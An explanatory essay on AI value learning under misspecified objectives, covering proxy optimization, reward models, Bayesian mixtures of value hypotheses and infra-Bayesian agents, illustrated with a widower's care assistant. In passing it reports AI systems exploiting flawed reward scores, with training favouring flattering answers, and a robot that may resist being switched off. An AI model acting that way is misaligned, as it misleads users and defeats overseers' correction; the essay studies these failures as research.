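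Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that true utility eventually falls below any given level under a condition they call compactness. Roughly, the condition is that continuing to change the world in any direction eventually leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts the result about unmentioned features but thinks compactness is the wrong explanation of the harm.

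One of Neth's objections is that their theorem guarantees harm only if some feature the proxy leaves out can fall far enough. Suppose x is happiness and y is beauty, neither can go below 0, and 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. True utility is x + y, but the proxy counts only x. A robot that maximizes the proxy ends with no beauty and happiness of about 4.25. Someone who started with 3 of each is worse off, because her total fell from 6 to about 4.25. Someone who started with 2 of each is slightly better off, because her total was 4. The feasible set is compact in both cases.

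Neth's other objection is that compactness rules out every utility function that has a lowest value. One can squeeze x + y onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of any two states, and compactness then fails, though the robot does exactly the same damage. Neth replaces it with two conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in the best affordable states, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. The robot then never reaches a best state.
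- Actual Balance: some unmentioned feature is above its minimum today, and every affordable state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. The robot then eventually leaves the person worse off than if it had done nothing.

The person who started with 3 of each satisfies Actual Balance, and the person who started with 2 of each doesn't. Actual Balance also needs only a ranking of states, so it avoids disputes about how to scale one utility function against another. Like the original theorem, it describes where optimization ends but not how long that takes.

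Neither of these papers concerns a prior, but an agent with a prior in effect maximizes the mixture of its hypotheses. If none of the hypotheses depends on some feature, the mixture doesn't depend on it either, whatever the weights are. The proof then applies to the mixture, provided that the freed resources can increase some other feature that raises the mixture's value. Evidence doesn't help, because it changes only the weights. A worst-case rule doesn't help either, because if several utilities don't depend on a feature, neither does the lowest of them. Neth makes the related point that a set of proxies can still miss what nobody can measure.

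If the widower's assistant manages his money, it will stop buying dog food, because the food achieves nothing under either of its hypotheses and the same money would pay for a softer chair or more taxi rides. It will keep paying for the dog only while the dog also serves comfort or independence better than anything else at the price. When the widower protests, the assistant will treat the protest as evidence about comfort and independence, because it has no other hypotheses to consider.

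Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot could leave unmentioned attributes as they are, or the person could keep revising the proxy as the world changes. They prove that combining the two reaches the best state if the person always gives the robot the attributes that currently matter most and least to her at the margin. Neth objects that she would need to be able to measure every attribute, and people use proxies because they can't. He finds it more realistic to stop the optimization when things start getting worse. This requires someone to notice in time and the robot to let itself be switched off, and his own work on the off-switch game shows that the robot may not allow it.

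Recent work finds the same structure in language models, which developers often train on a reward model, a learned score that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method, treats the exploitation of flawed scores as a case of decision-making with a misspecified model. On this view, the important question is how reliable the score is for the unusual answers that optimization produces. Its accuracy there may differ from its accuracy on preferences people have already expressed.

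*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the score as α times an answer's true acceptability plus (1 − α) times an irrelevant feature that raters happened to reward. Suppose α is 0.6 and the irrelevant feature is flattery. A plain answer with acceptability 0.8 and flattery 0.1 scores 0.52, while a flattering one with acceptability 0.5 and flattery 0.9 scores 0.66, so training favors the worse answer. The paper gives an example in which training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the score looked predictive beforehand. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), a working paper, considers two possible reward functions that differ only where human feedback is faulty. It derives a lower bound for what a learner can achieve there with a limited number of questions, and looks for the least extra information that would remove the limit.

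### A robot arm and a cup

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when people try to teach a robot something it cannot represent. A robot arm carries a cup across a table, and a person can push the arm to change its path. The robot treats each push as evidence about how much weight to give the features it knows, such as the cup's height above the table. If someone pushes the arm away from her body, and the robot has no feature for distance from people, it may detect only that the cup is now closer to the table and learn to carry it lower.

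The researchers gave the robot a way to judge whether a push was about any feature it knew. It calculates the gentlest push that would have changed its known features in the same way. If the person's push was close to that, the robot learns from it as usual. If the person used much more force than necessary, she was probably trying to change something else, so the robot learns little or nothing.

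Twelve people pushed a robot arm once per movement, aiming to correct one feature, while the arm simply followed its path. The researchers then calculated what the robot would have inferred if it had or hadn't known about that feature. Pushes were significantly more efficient in the calculations where the robot knew the feature (p = 0.0017). Pushes aimed at unknown features still noticeably changed the known ones, so a robot that trusted every push would have learned things people didn't mean to teach it.

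In the main experiment, 12 people from the university each corrected the robot in four tasks, without knowing how the two learning methods worked. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In one task of each pair, the robot lacked the feature the person was trying to correct. When it lacked the feature, the cautious method kept the robot's path significantly closer to the desired one than ordinary learning did (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991). In a questionnaire, participants reported less unintended learning with the cautious method, but they didn't rate the robot as better at finishing or understanding the task.

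The study was small, and ten of its 12 participants had technical backgrounds. Caution also kept the robot from learning the wrong thing without teaching it what the person wanted, and Bobu and colleagues write that it should ideally identify the missing feature as well. Their 2020 follow-up extended the method from pushes to full demonstrations. In later work by Bobu and others, people taught the robot a missing feature directly by guiding the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) studies which questions a system should ask people when its reward is underspecified.

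The method works because an inefficient push is visible. The widower's refusals don't differ in this way, because saying no takes the same effort whether he is thinking of his comfort or his dog.

### When the behavior model is wrong

A robot can infer the wrong utility function even when the right one is among its candidates, if it is mistaken about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this kind of error. For example, suppose a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

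The researchers simulated people who demonstrate a route across a grid that contains lava, and robots that infer from the route how much the person minds lava and long walks. Every run started with the true values in the robot's prior. They varied how the person's real options overlapped with the options the robot assumed, and ran 24 cases of each kind. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. The median regret was zero in every kind of case, because a robot with moderately wrong beliefs often chose the same route as it would have with correct ones.

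The averages differed much more. When the robot assumed the person had all of her real options plus a better route that she didn't have, average regret was 0.23 and the maximum was 1.6. When she also had options that the robot didn't know about, the average was 2.06 and the maximum was 24.7. In the worst cases, the person had only bad routes and chose the least bad. The robot thought that shorter, drier routes were available, so it concluded that she wanted to walk a long way through lava, when in fact she wanted to avoid it.

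Some errors of this kind do no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the person would give the same demonstration from either set of options, and if each pairing of real and assumed options is as likely as its reverse. They advise erring toward assuming that people had many options. But they mostly drew the sets of options at random, and real people overlook things in systematic ways. In one test, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, as people might because the word "goal" suggests an ending, and that small bias produced a regret of 0.67.

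Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyze how much error in a behavior model can be tolerated when inferring a reward function from behavior. The simplest model assumes that people always choose perfectly, and it tolerates no error. A common alternative, the Boltzmann model, makes better actions exponentially more likely. If the designer needs to know only the best course of action, this model is fairly robust, since it works as long as the person might take any action but is most likely to take the best one. If she needs the full ranking of courses of action, the model can be wrong only about how noisy the person's choices are. An agent that averages over hypotheses needs to know even more, since it uses the sizes of utilities as well as their order.

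None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate, the factor by which a reward's value to a person shrinks with each step of delay. Suppose the robot assumes 0.99 and the person uses 0.98. We can give each state s any number Φ(s) and add 0.99 × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′. With a discount rate of 0.99, these additions cancel along every path, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state. The new reward function therefore predicts the same behavior as the old one, and the robot can't tell them apart. With a discount rate of 0.98, the additions don't fully cancel, and each arrival at s′ earns an extra 0.01 × Φ(s′). This extra reward can be arbitrarily large because Φ can be.

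Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a nearly correct discount rate doesn't guarantee nearly correct results, as they had supposed it would in their first paper. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all courses of action identically. Even a tiny error in the assumed discount rate can put the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one, which makes it nearly unrelated to what the person wants. Small mistakes about how actions change the world can have the same effect. Published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, so designers can't expect to get the rate exactly right.

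Skalse and Abate's observer knows almost everything about how a person turns wishes into behavior, whereas the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem knows nothing about it. But Skalse and Abate's results cover the worst case, and a prior that gives little weight to contrived reward functions might avoid most of the problems they describe. Behavior models can also fail in ways that no choice of discount rate would fix. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to model people's mistakes assume a fixed way of behaving, though people are often still finding out what they like. The old man may refuse help in the first month only because he has never had any.

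Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the set of possible reward functions could remove the pairs the robot confuses. They add that this isn't straightforward, because the designer would have to make sure the set still contains the true reward function.

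## Whether the set of candidates can be made wide enough

Nobody knows how to check that the candidates include the true utility function for human values. They may not need to include it, though, if the mixture comes close enough to it to produce nearly the same choices.

### What "close enough" has to mean

Let U be the true utility function and M the mixture, and suppose that they differ by at most d on every action the agent could take. Let a be the best action under M and b the best action under U. Then

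U(a) ≥ M(a) − d ≥ M(b) − d ≥ U(b) − 2d.

The agent therefore loses at most 2d by maximizing M instead of U. The outer steps hold because M and U differ by at most d, and the middle step holds because a is the best action under M. The value M assigns to a is also at most d too high. The 2d bound can't be improved in general. For example, if light help is worth 6 and full care 4, but M puts both at 5, then d is 1 and an agent that breaks the tie by choosing full care loses 2.

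The condition has to hold for every available action, and being close on average isn't enough. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible actions with true values between 0 and 10, and M is exactly right about 999 of them. The remaining action is worth 0, but its value under M is 100. The average error is 0.1, and a designer who checked 50 random actions would have a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. The agent will still pick the bad action, because it has the highest score.

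Closeness in familiar situations fails in the same way. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies systems that write several answers and submit the one with the highest learned score. It assumes that the learned and true scores are both weighted sums of an answer's features. The weights agree on the features that matter in familiar answers, but may differ without limit on the others. Familiar answers hardly vary in those other features, so the two scores rank them alike. But the more answers the system writes, the more likely it is to produce one that wins because of a feature that shouldn't count.

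### How much weight the truth needs

Even if the true utility function is among the candidates, it may have too little weight to affect what the agent does. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* includes a quick worst-case estimate. Every hypothesis is scaled so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1, and the true one has weight w. Suppose one action scores 1 under the true hypothesis and 0 under all the others, while a second action does the reverse. The first action then has an expected score of w and the second 1 − w. If w is below one half, the agent takes the second action, which gives the person the worst possible outcome.

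Suppose each hypothesis scores actions from 0 to 1, with its best action at 1. If the true hypothesis has a weight w above one half, the person is guaranteed some utility. The best action under the true hypothesis scores at least w in the mixture, so the action the agent chooses does too. The other hypotheses can contribute at most 1 − w of that score, so the true utility of the chosen action is at least (2w − 1)/w. This is one third at a weight of 60% and about 0.89 at 90%.

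Demski explains that a weight sets the rate at which the agent trades one hypothesis against another, and doesn't reserve a share of the resources for each. An agent that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to staples has no particular reason to make some of each. It might look for an object that serves as both, but if such objects are less efficient to make, it will produce only paperclips or only staples.

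Demski expects real cases to be better than this, because plausible hypotheses have to fit the same evidence and so tend to agree. If every other hypothesis stays within 0.05 of the true one on every action, the mixture is within 0.045 of the truth even if the true hypothesis has a weight of only 10%, and the agent loses at most 0.09. But the evidence only gives reason to expect agreement about the kinds of action it came from. Unfamiliar plans far outnumber familiar ones, and the hypotheses differ more about them, so Demski thinks a hard search may well end with one. Some hypotheses may score the winning plan very low without bringing its average down enough to stop it from winning.

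Armstrong replied that the one-half estimate is right only if the true utility is roughly proportional to resources. Many things people value lose most of their value when one ingredient is missing. Suppose the widower's assistant gives 5% to the hypothesis that his dog matters. Not buying dog food would lose 0.9 under that hypothesis, and spending the money on extra taxi rides would gain 0.01 under the others. The assistant compares 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 with 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 and keeps buying the food. But if the taxi rides gained 0.1 under the other hypotheses, it would stop. Demski was reluctant to rely on assumptions about resources.

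A commenter on Demski's essay suggested that the list may not need to include the true values, as long as any action that is terrible according to them is also terrible according to some hypothesis on the list. For example, the widower's assistant might consider the hypothesis that he dislikes having strangers in the house. That is false, but it counts against full care as heavily as the truth does. The commenter wants the agent to ask a person before taking any action that is terrible according to even one plausible hypothesis.

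Demski answered that an agent that averages over hypotheses will give up only a limited amount to get information. Once it has learned all it can, it may override the remaining objections. An agent could instead raise each hypothesis's utility to the power of that hypothesis's weight and multiply the results, so that an outcome scoring 0 under any hypothesis scores 0 overall. If a fixed budget is split between two hypotheses and each one's utility is its share, a hypothesis with a weight of 10% gets 10% of the budget under this rule and nothing under averaging. Demski mentions the rule only to show that there are alternatives to averaging, and suspects it has problems. One is that a single absurd hypothesis that gives 0 to everything the agent can do would make all actions equal, and a list long enough to contain every needed veto is likely to include some absurd hypotheses.

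### Every computable utility function

The most ambitious set of candidates contains every utility function that a computer program can calculate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all be equally likely. The usual solution is a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to functions with shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff introduced this kind of prior for prediction in the 1960s. If human values are computable, it gives the true function some weight.

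But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Adding a translator lets a program run in another language, so switching languages changes lengths by at most the length of the translator. Switching does limited harm to prediction, because it changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that agents that act have no such guarantee. They study AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which gives some weight to every computable environment and maximizes expected reward.

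One of their constructions starts from any computable policy, such as doing nothing. They choose a programming language in which a very short program describes an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. The agent can begin 99% sure that it is in this environment. While it follows the policy, it observes exactly what it would in the normal environment, so its confidence never falls. With rewards between 0 and 1, it expects at most about 0.01 from deviating. It will therefore do nothing for as long as it expects more reward than that from doing nothing, even though the true environment is among its hypotheses.

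Leike and Hutter call such languages unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily languages simulate each other, but proved that his method has no solution. Requiring a language to have a short translator to some reference language still leaves the reference language to be chosen. The agent could also explore more, but then it would try things it believes are very likely to be disastrous.

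These results are about environments, though a similar construction seems possible for values. A utility function could match an ordinary one as long as the assistant carries on as it does now, and give the lowest score to everything after a change. If asking the old man counts as a change, an assistant whose prior favors this function will never ask. A sensible designer wouldn't choose a language that favors it, but she would be relying on her own judgment, which the long list was supposed to make unnecessary. Her choice would also matter most where evidence can't correct it, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's example of opposite wishes that produce the same behavior.

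### Values defined by a procedure

Armstrong includes the true values by definition. In his reply to Demski, he agrees that the guarantee requires the true utility function to be among the candidates, and says he defines that function as the output of a construction process. The designer writes down normative assumptions, which determine how each observation changes the estimate of a person's values. Whatever the process produces is the person's utility function, so the candidates include it if they cover every possible output.

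Suppose the process is to interview the widower about twenty pairs of arrangements, discard any answers he later takes back, and calculate how much weight he gives to comfort, independence and company. The assistant is then uncertain about an ordinary fact, how the interviews would turn out. But if no question involves animals, the output ignores the dog and is still correct by definition. The assistant can meet its guarantee while the widower is miserable. The definition makes the guarantee apply, but the designer still has to judge whether the procedure is good.

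Armstrong's partial answer is that a procedure only has to recognize problems when they come up, not anticipate them all. In the widower's case, the rules might reopen the interviews whenever he objects to something they didn't cover. Demski suspects that people will design a sturdier procedure if they assume that the truth is not among their hypotheses. They could then do without an enormous set of hypotheses, which they may not be able to handle anyway, and their approach would better fit the fact that humans don't exactly have utility functions. Demski added that more thought about Armstrong's point might change this opinion.

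### A hypothesis called "none of these"

Philosophers of science have a similar problem with theories that nobody has thought of yet. In 1970, Abner Shimony proposed that scientists keep a catch-all hypothesis, which says that none of the listed theories is true. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) explains that without one, a hypothesis with no competitors ends up with a probability of 1 however badly it predicts the evidence, unless the evidence rules it out completely. It also quotes I. J. Good's warning that if the only explanation anyone can find was very unlikely to begin with, that is evidence that people have overlooked another.

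A catch-all hypothesis, "none of these", makes no predictions, so Bayes' rule can't update it. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn leave its probabilities as unspecified symbols in a 2016 framework they call open-minded Bayesianism. Scientists can then compare the listed theories with each other, and a new theory takes its probability from the catch-all. But an agent that has to act needs actual numbers. Its designer could assume, for example, that under "none of these" every possible number of refusals is equally likely.

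Suppose the widower's assistant starts with 1% probability on this catch-all and splits the rest equally between "comfort" and "independence". After he refuses 20 of 100 offers, the catch-all rises to about 14%. After he refuses 40 of 200, it rises to about 91%, whereas an assistant without a catch-all would be 99.99% sure of "comfort". If the dog were nervous only one day in ten, the refusals would match "comfort" perfectly, and the catch-all would fall to about 0.1%.

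The designer also has to decide what an action is worth if none of the hypotheses is true. If she puts every action at 0, the catch-all has no effect on the ranking. After 200 offers, the assistant would give the catch-all a probability of 91% and still arrange full care. If she gives full care −40 under the catch-all and light help its usual 6, full care is worth only about 2.4 after 100 offers, and the assistant stays with light help. But to pick −40, she had to suppose that a stranger in the house all day might do harm for some unknown reason, which is already a guess about his values. A penalty on every large change would also block changes he would welcome.

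She might get the numbers from experience. Schipper (2024) points out in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* that people can have beliefs about how often something new will turn up without having beliefs about what it will be. In a model the geneticist Warren Ewens developed in 1972, the probability that the next item is of a new kind is θ/(θ + n) after n items, where θ measures how varied the source is. With θ = 2, a designer would expect 98 clients to reveal about eight different main concerns, and would give the next client a 2% chance of having a new one. She could also record how much harm each surprise did, or would have done, and use the average for the catch-all. This would work for a care company, but a designer working for humanity as a whole has no series of past clients to learn from.

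Eventually the widower's daughter may mention the dog. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the next step "extending the conversation", which *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) describes as adding the new model and recalculating. The rules do little to determine what weight the new hypothesis should get. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) proposes a rule for people who learn of new possibilities and receive evidence at the same time. The rule restricts the probabilities of the new possibilities only as far as ordinary Bayesian reasoning does. Another proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities unchanged. Schipper shows that the best-known models of novelty, including Ewens's, follow it. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that reverse Bayesianism isn't a general requirement, because a new possibility can bear on the old ones. For example,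 learning about the dog could reasonably make the designer doubt that the refusals had anything to do with independence.

### Hypotheses written by a language model

Language models can suggest value hypotheses that the designer never thought of, including while the system is in use. Most such systems keep a few hypotheses written in words, weight each one by how well it explains what a person does, drop those with low weights and have the model write replacements. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses this method to work out what someone is thinking. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a model suggests which restaurants an agent might prefer and judges the suggestions by where the agent goes.

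*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extended assistance games in this direction. In the standard game, the human has one fixed goal from a known set. In the extended game, a person can start by asking for cake ingredients, narrow this to a vanilla cake for 12, and later add that it must contain no dairy. A language model proposes sets of goals during the conversation. In one version, it also compares the sets in pairs and keeps those that win most often. The researchers tested the system on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding, with language models playing the users and scoring most of the results. In every domain, at least one version matched or beat systems without an explicit list of goals, at a slightly higher cost per round.

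A smaller test in the same paper, using 30 multiple-choice questions with five options each, separates choosing among hypotheses from thinking of them. When the right answer was guaranteed to be among 20 candidates, the pairwise method found it every time, while asking a model directly for the most likely candidate worked about 60% of the time. When a model wrote ten candidates itself, with no guarantee that any was right, the pairwise method succeeded only 33% of the time, no better than answering the questions without any candidates. The test wasn't about anyone's preferences, but it shows how much a good method of weighing hypotheses can depend on the right one being among them.

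*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao et al., 2026) tested a similar method on preference data. Its system keeps five hypotheses about a user, such as that she likes short, practical answers. For each hypothesis, a language model scores the available replies, and a formula turns the scores into the probability of the reply she chose. The system multiplies the hypothesis's weight by that probability. If two hypotheses become too similar, the system merges them and adds a new one about another aspect of her preferences.

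The study used conversations from 50 real people and 50 simulated users. After 20 turns, the system predicted the real users' choices 61% of the time, compared with 54% for the best alternative, which kept a running summary of each user's preferences. For the simulated users, the figures were 38% and 30%. Without the system's long-term store of further hypotheses, accuracy for the real users fell to 55%, so a wider set did help. However, the system can learn only from people's choices between replies, and predicting which reply someone will pick is much easier than finding out what she values.

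The prior in these systems comes from the language model's training. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) draws hypotheses from the model but never calculates the probability the model assigns to each one, because that is intractable. A designer using this method couldn't say what probability she had given "independence", let alone defend it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) adds that a model can make the choices a Bayesian would make without doing the calculation, so good behavior in tests doesn't establish that the model contains a posterior.

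A language model's suggestions seem to resemble human ones. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) modeled how people learn 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers from examples. Its system, which used five suggestions from a language model at a time, was better at predicting which rules people found hard than an earlier method that searched up to 500,000 programs. This is encouraging for ordinary concerns, since a model would probably think of the dog, as most people would if they visited the house, but it may also miss what most people would miss.

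*Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (Chari and Pattanaik, 2026) describes a system that had to discover a hidden rule about the numbers from 0 to 100 by asking whether particular numbers fit. A language model wrote the candidate rules, and Bayes' rule weighted them. In one run the rule was "multiples of 4", but after learning that 64 and 32 fit, the system was close to 100% sure of "powers of 2". It recovered only after it tested 36. It never found "one less than a prime" within 50 questions, with any of three ways of choosing them. Chari and Pattanaik conclude that better questions can't make up for hypotheses that the model almost never proposes.

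*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) allows an enormous set of hypotheses written as text, but still assumes that the set contains the true one.

### Learning without a true hypothesis

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, tries to avoid needing a complete description of the world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can specify some things and leave others open. The agent averages over uncertainties it can assign probabilities to, and for the rest it assumes the worst distribution in the set. When an observation rules out a possible future, ordinary Bayesian updating drops that future, but an infra-Bayesian agent keeps a record of how good it would have been. This prevents the agent from abandoning a plan that it considered best at the start.

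Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version. In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chooses between two options that each give a reward of 1 or 0. It knows only that the first gives a 1 with a probability between 30% and 70%, the second with a probability between 40% and 80%, and that these probabilities may change every round. It always picks the second, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so even if the first kept giving more, because someone might be making the first look good in order to lower its probability later.

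In another experiment, the higher-reward option sometimes carried a small risk of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds contained this trap, a Bayesian agent that thought only 1% did had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds contained the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent lost about 40 points relative to the best policy in a typical run, while the Bayesian agent with the correct prior lost about 0.4. Aryal and colleagues note that the infra-Bayesian agent's losses relative to the best policy keep growing in proportion to time. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves better limits on such losses in many cases, but doesn't establish when an agent could achieve them with a practical amount of computation.

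The guarantee still requires reality to lie within one of the sets, but this is a weaker condition than requiring an exact description of reality on the list. The guarantee is harder to use for values, partly because these experiments show the agent its true reward after every round, which nobody can do for human values. A designer could write that the widower likes comfort and leave the rest of his wishes open. If she puts no limit on those wishes, every action has an equally terrible worst case, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. To guide the agent, she has to state how much the wishes she left out could matter, which is the same kind of assumption as the d in the bound on the mixture.
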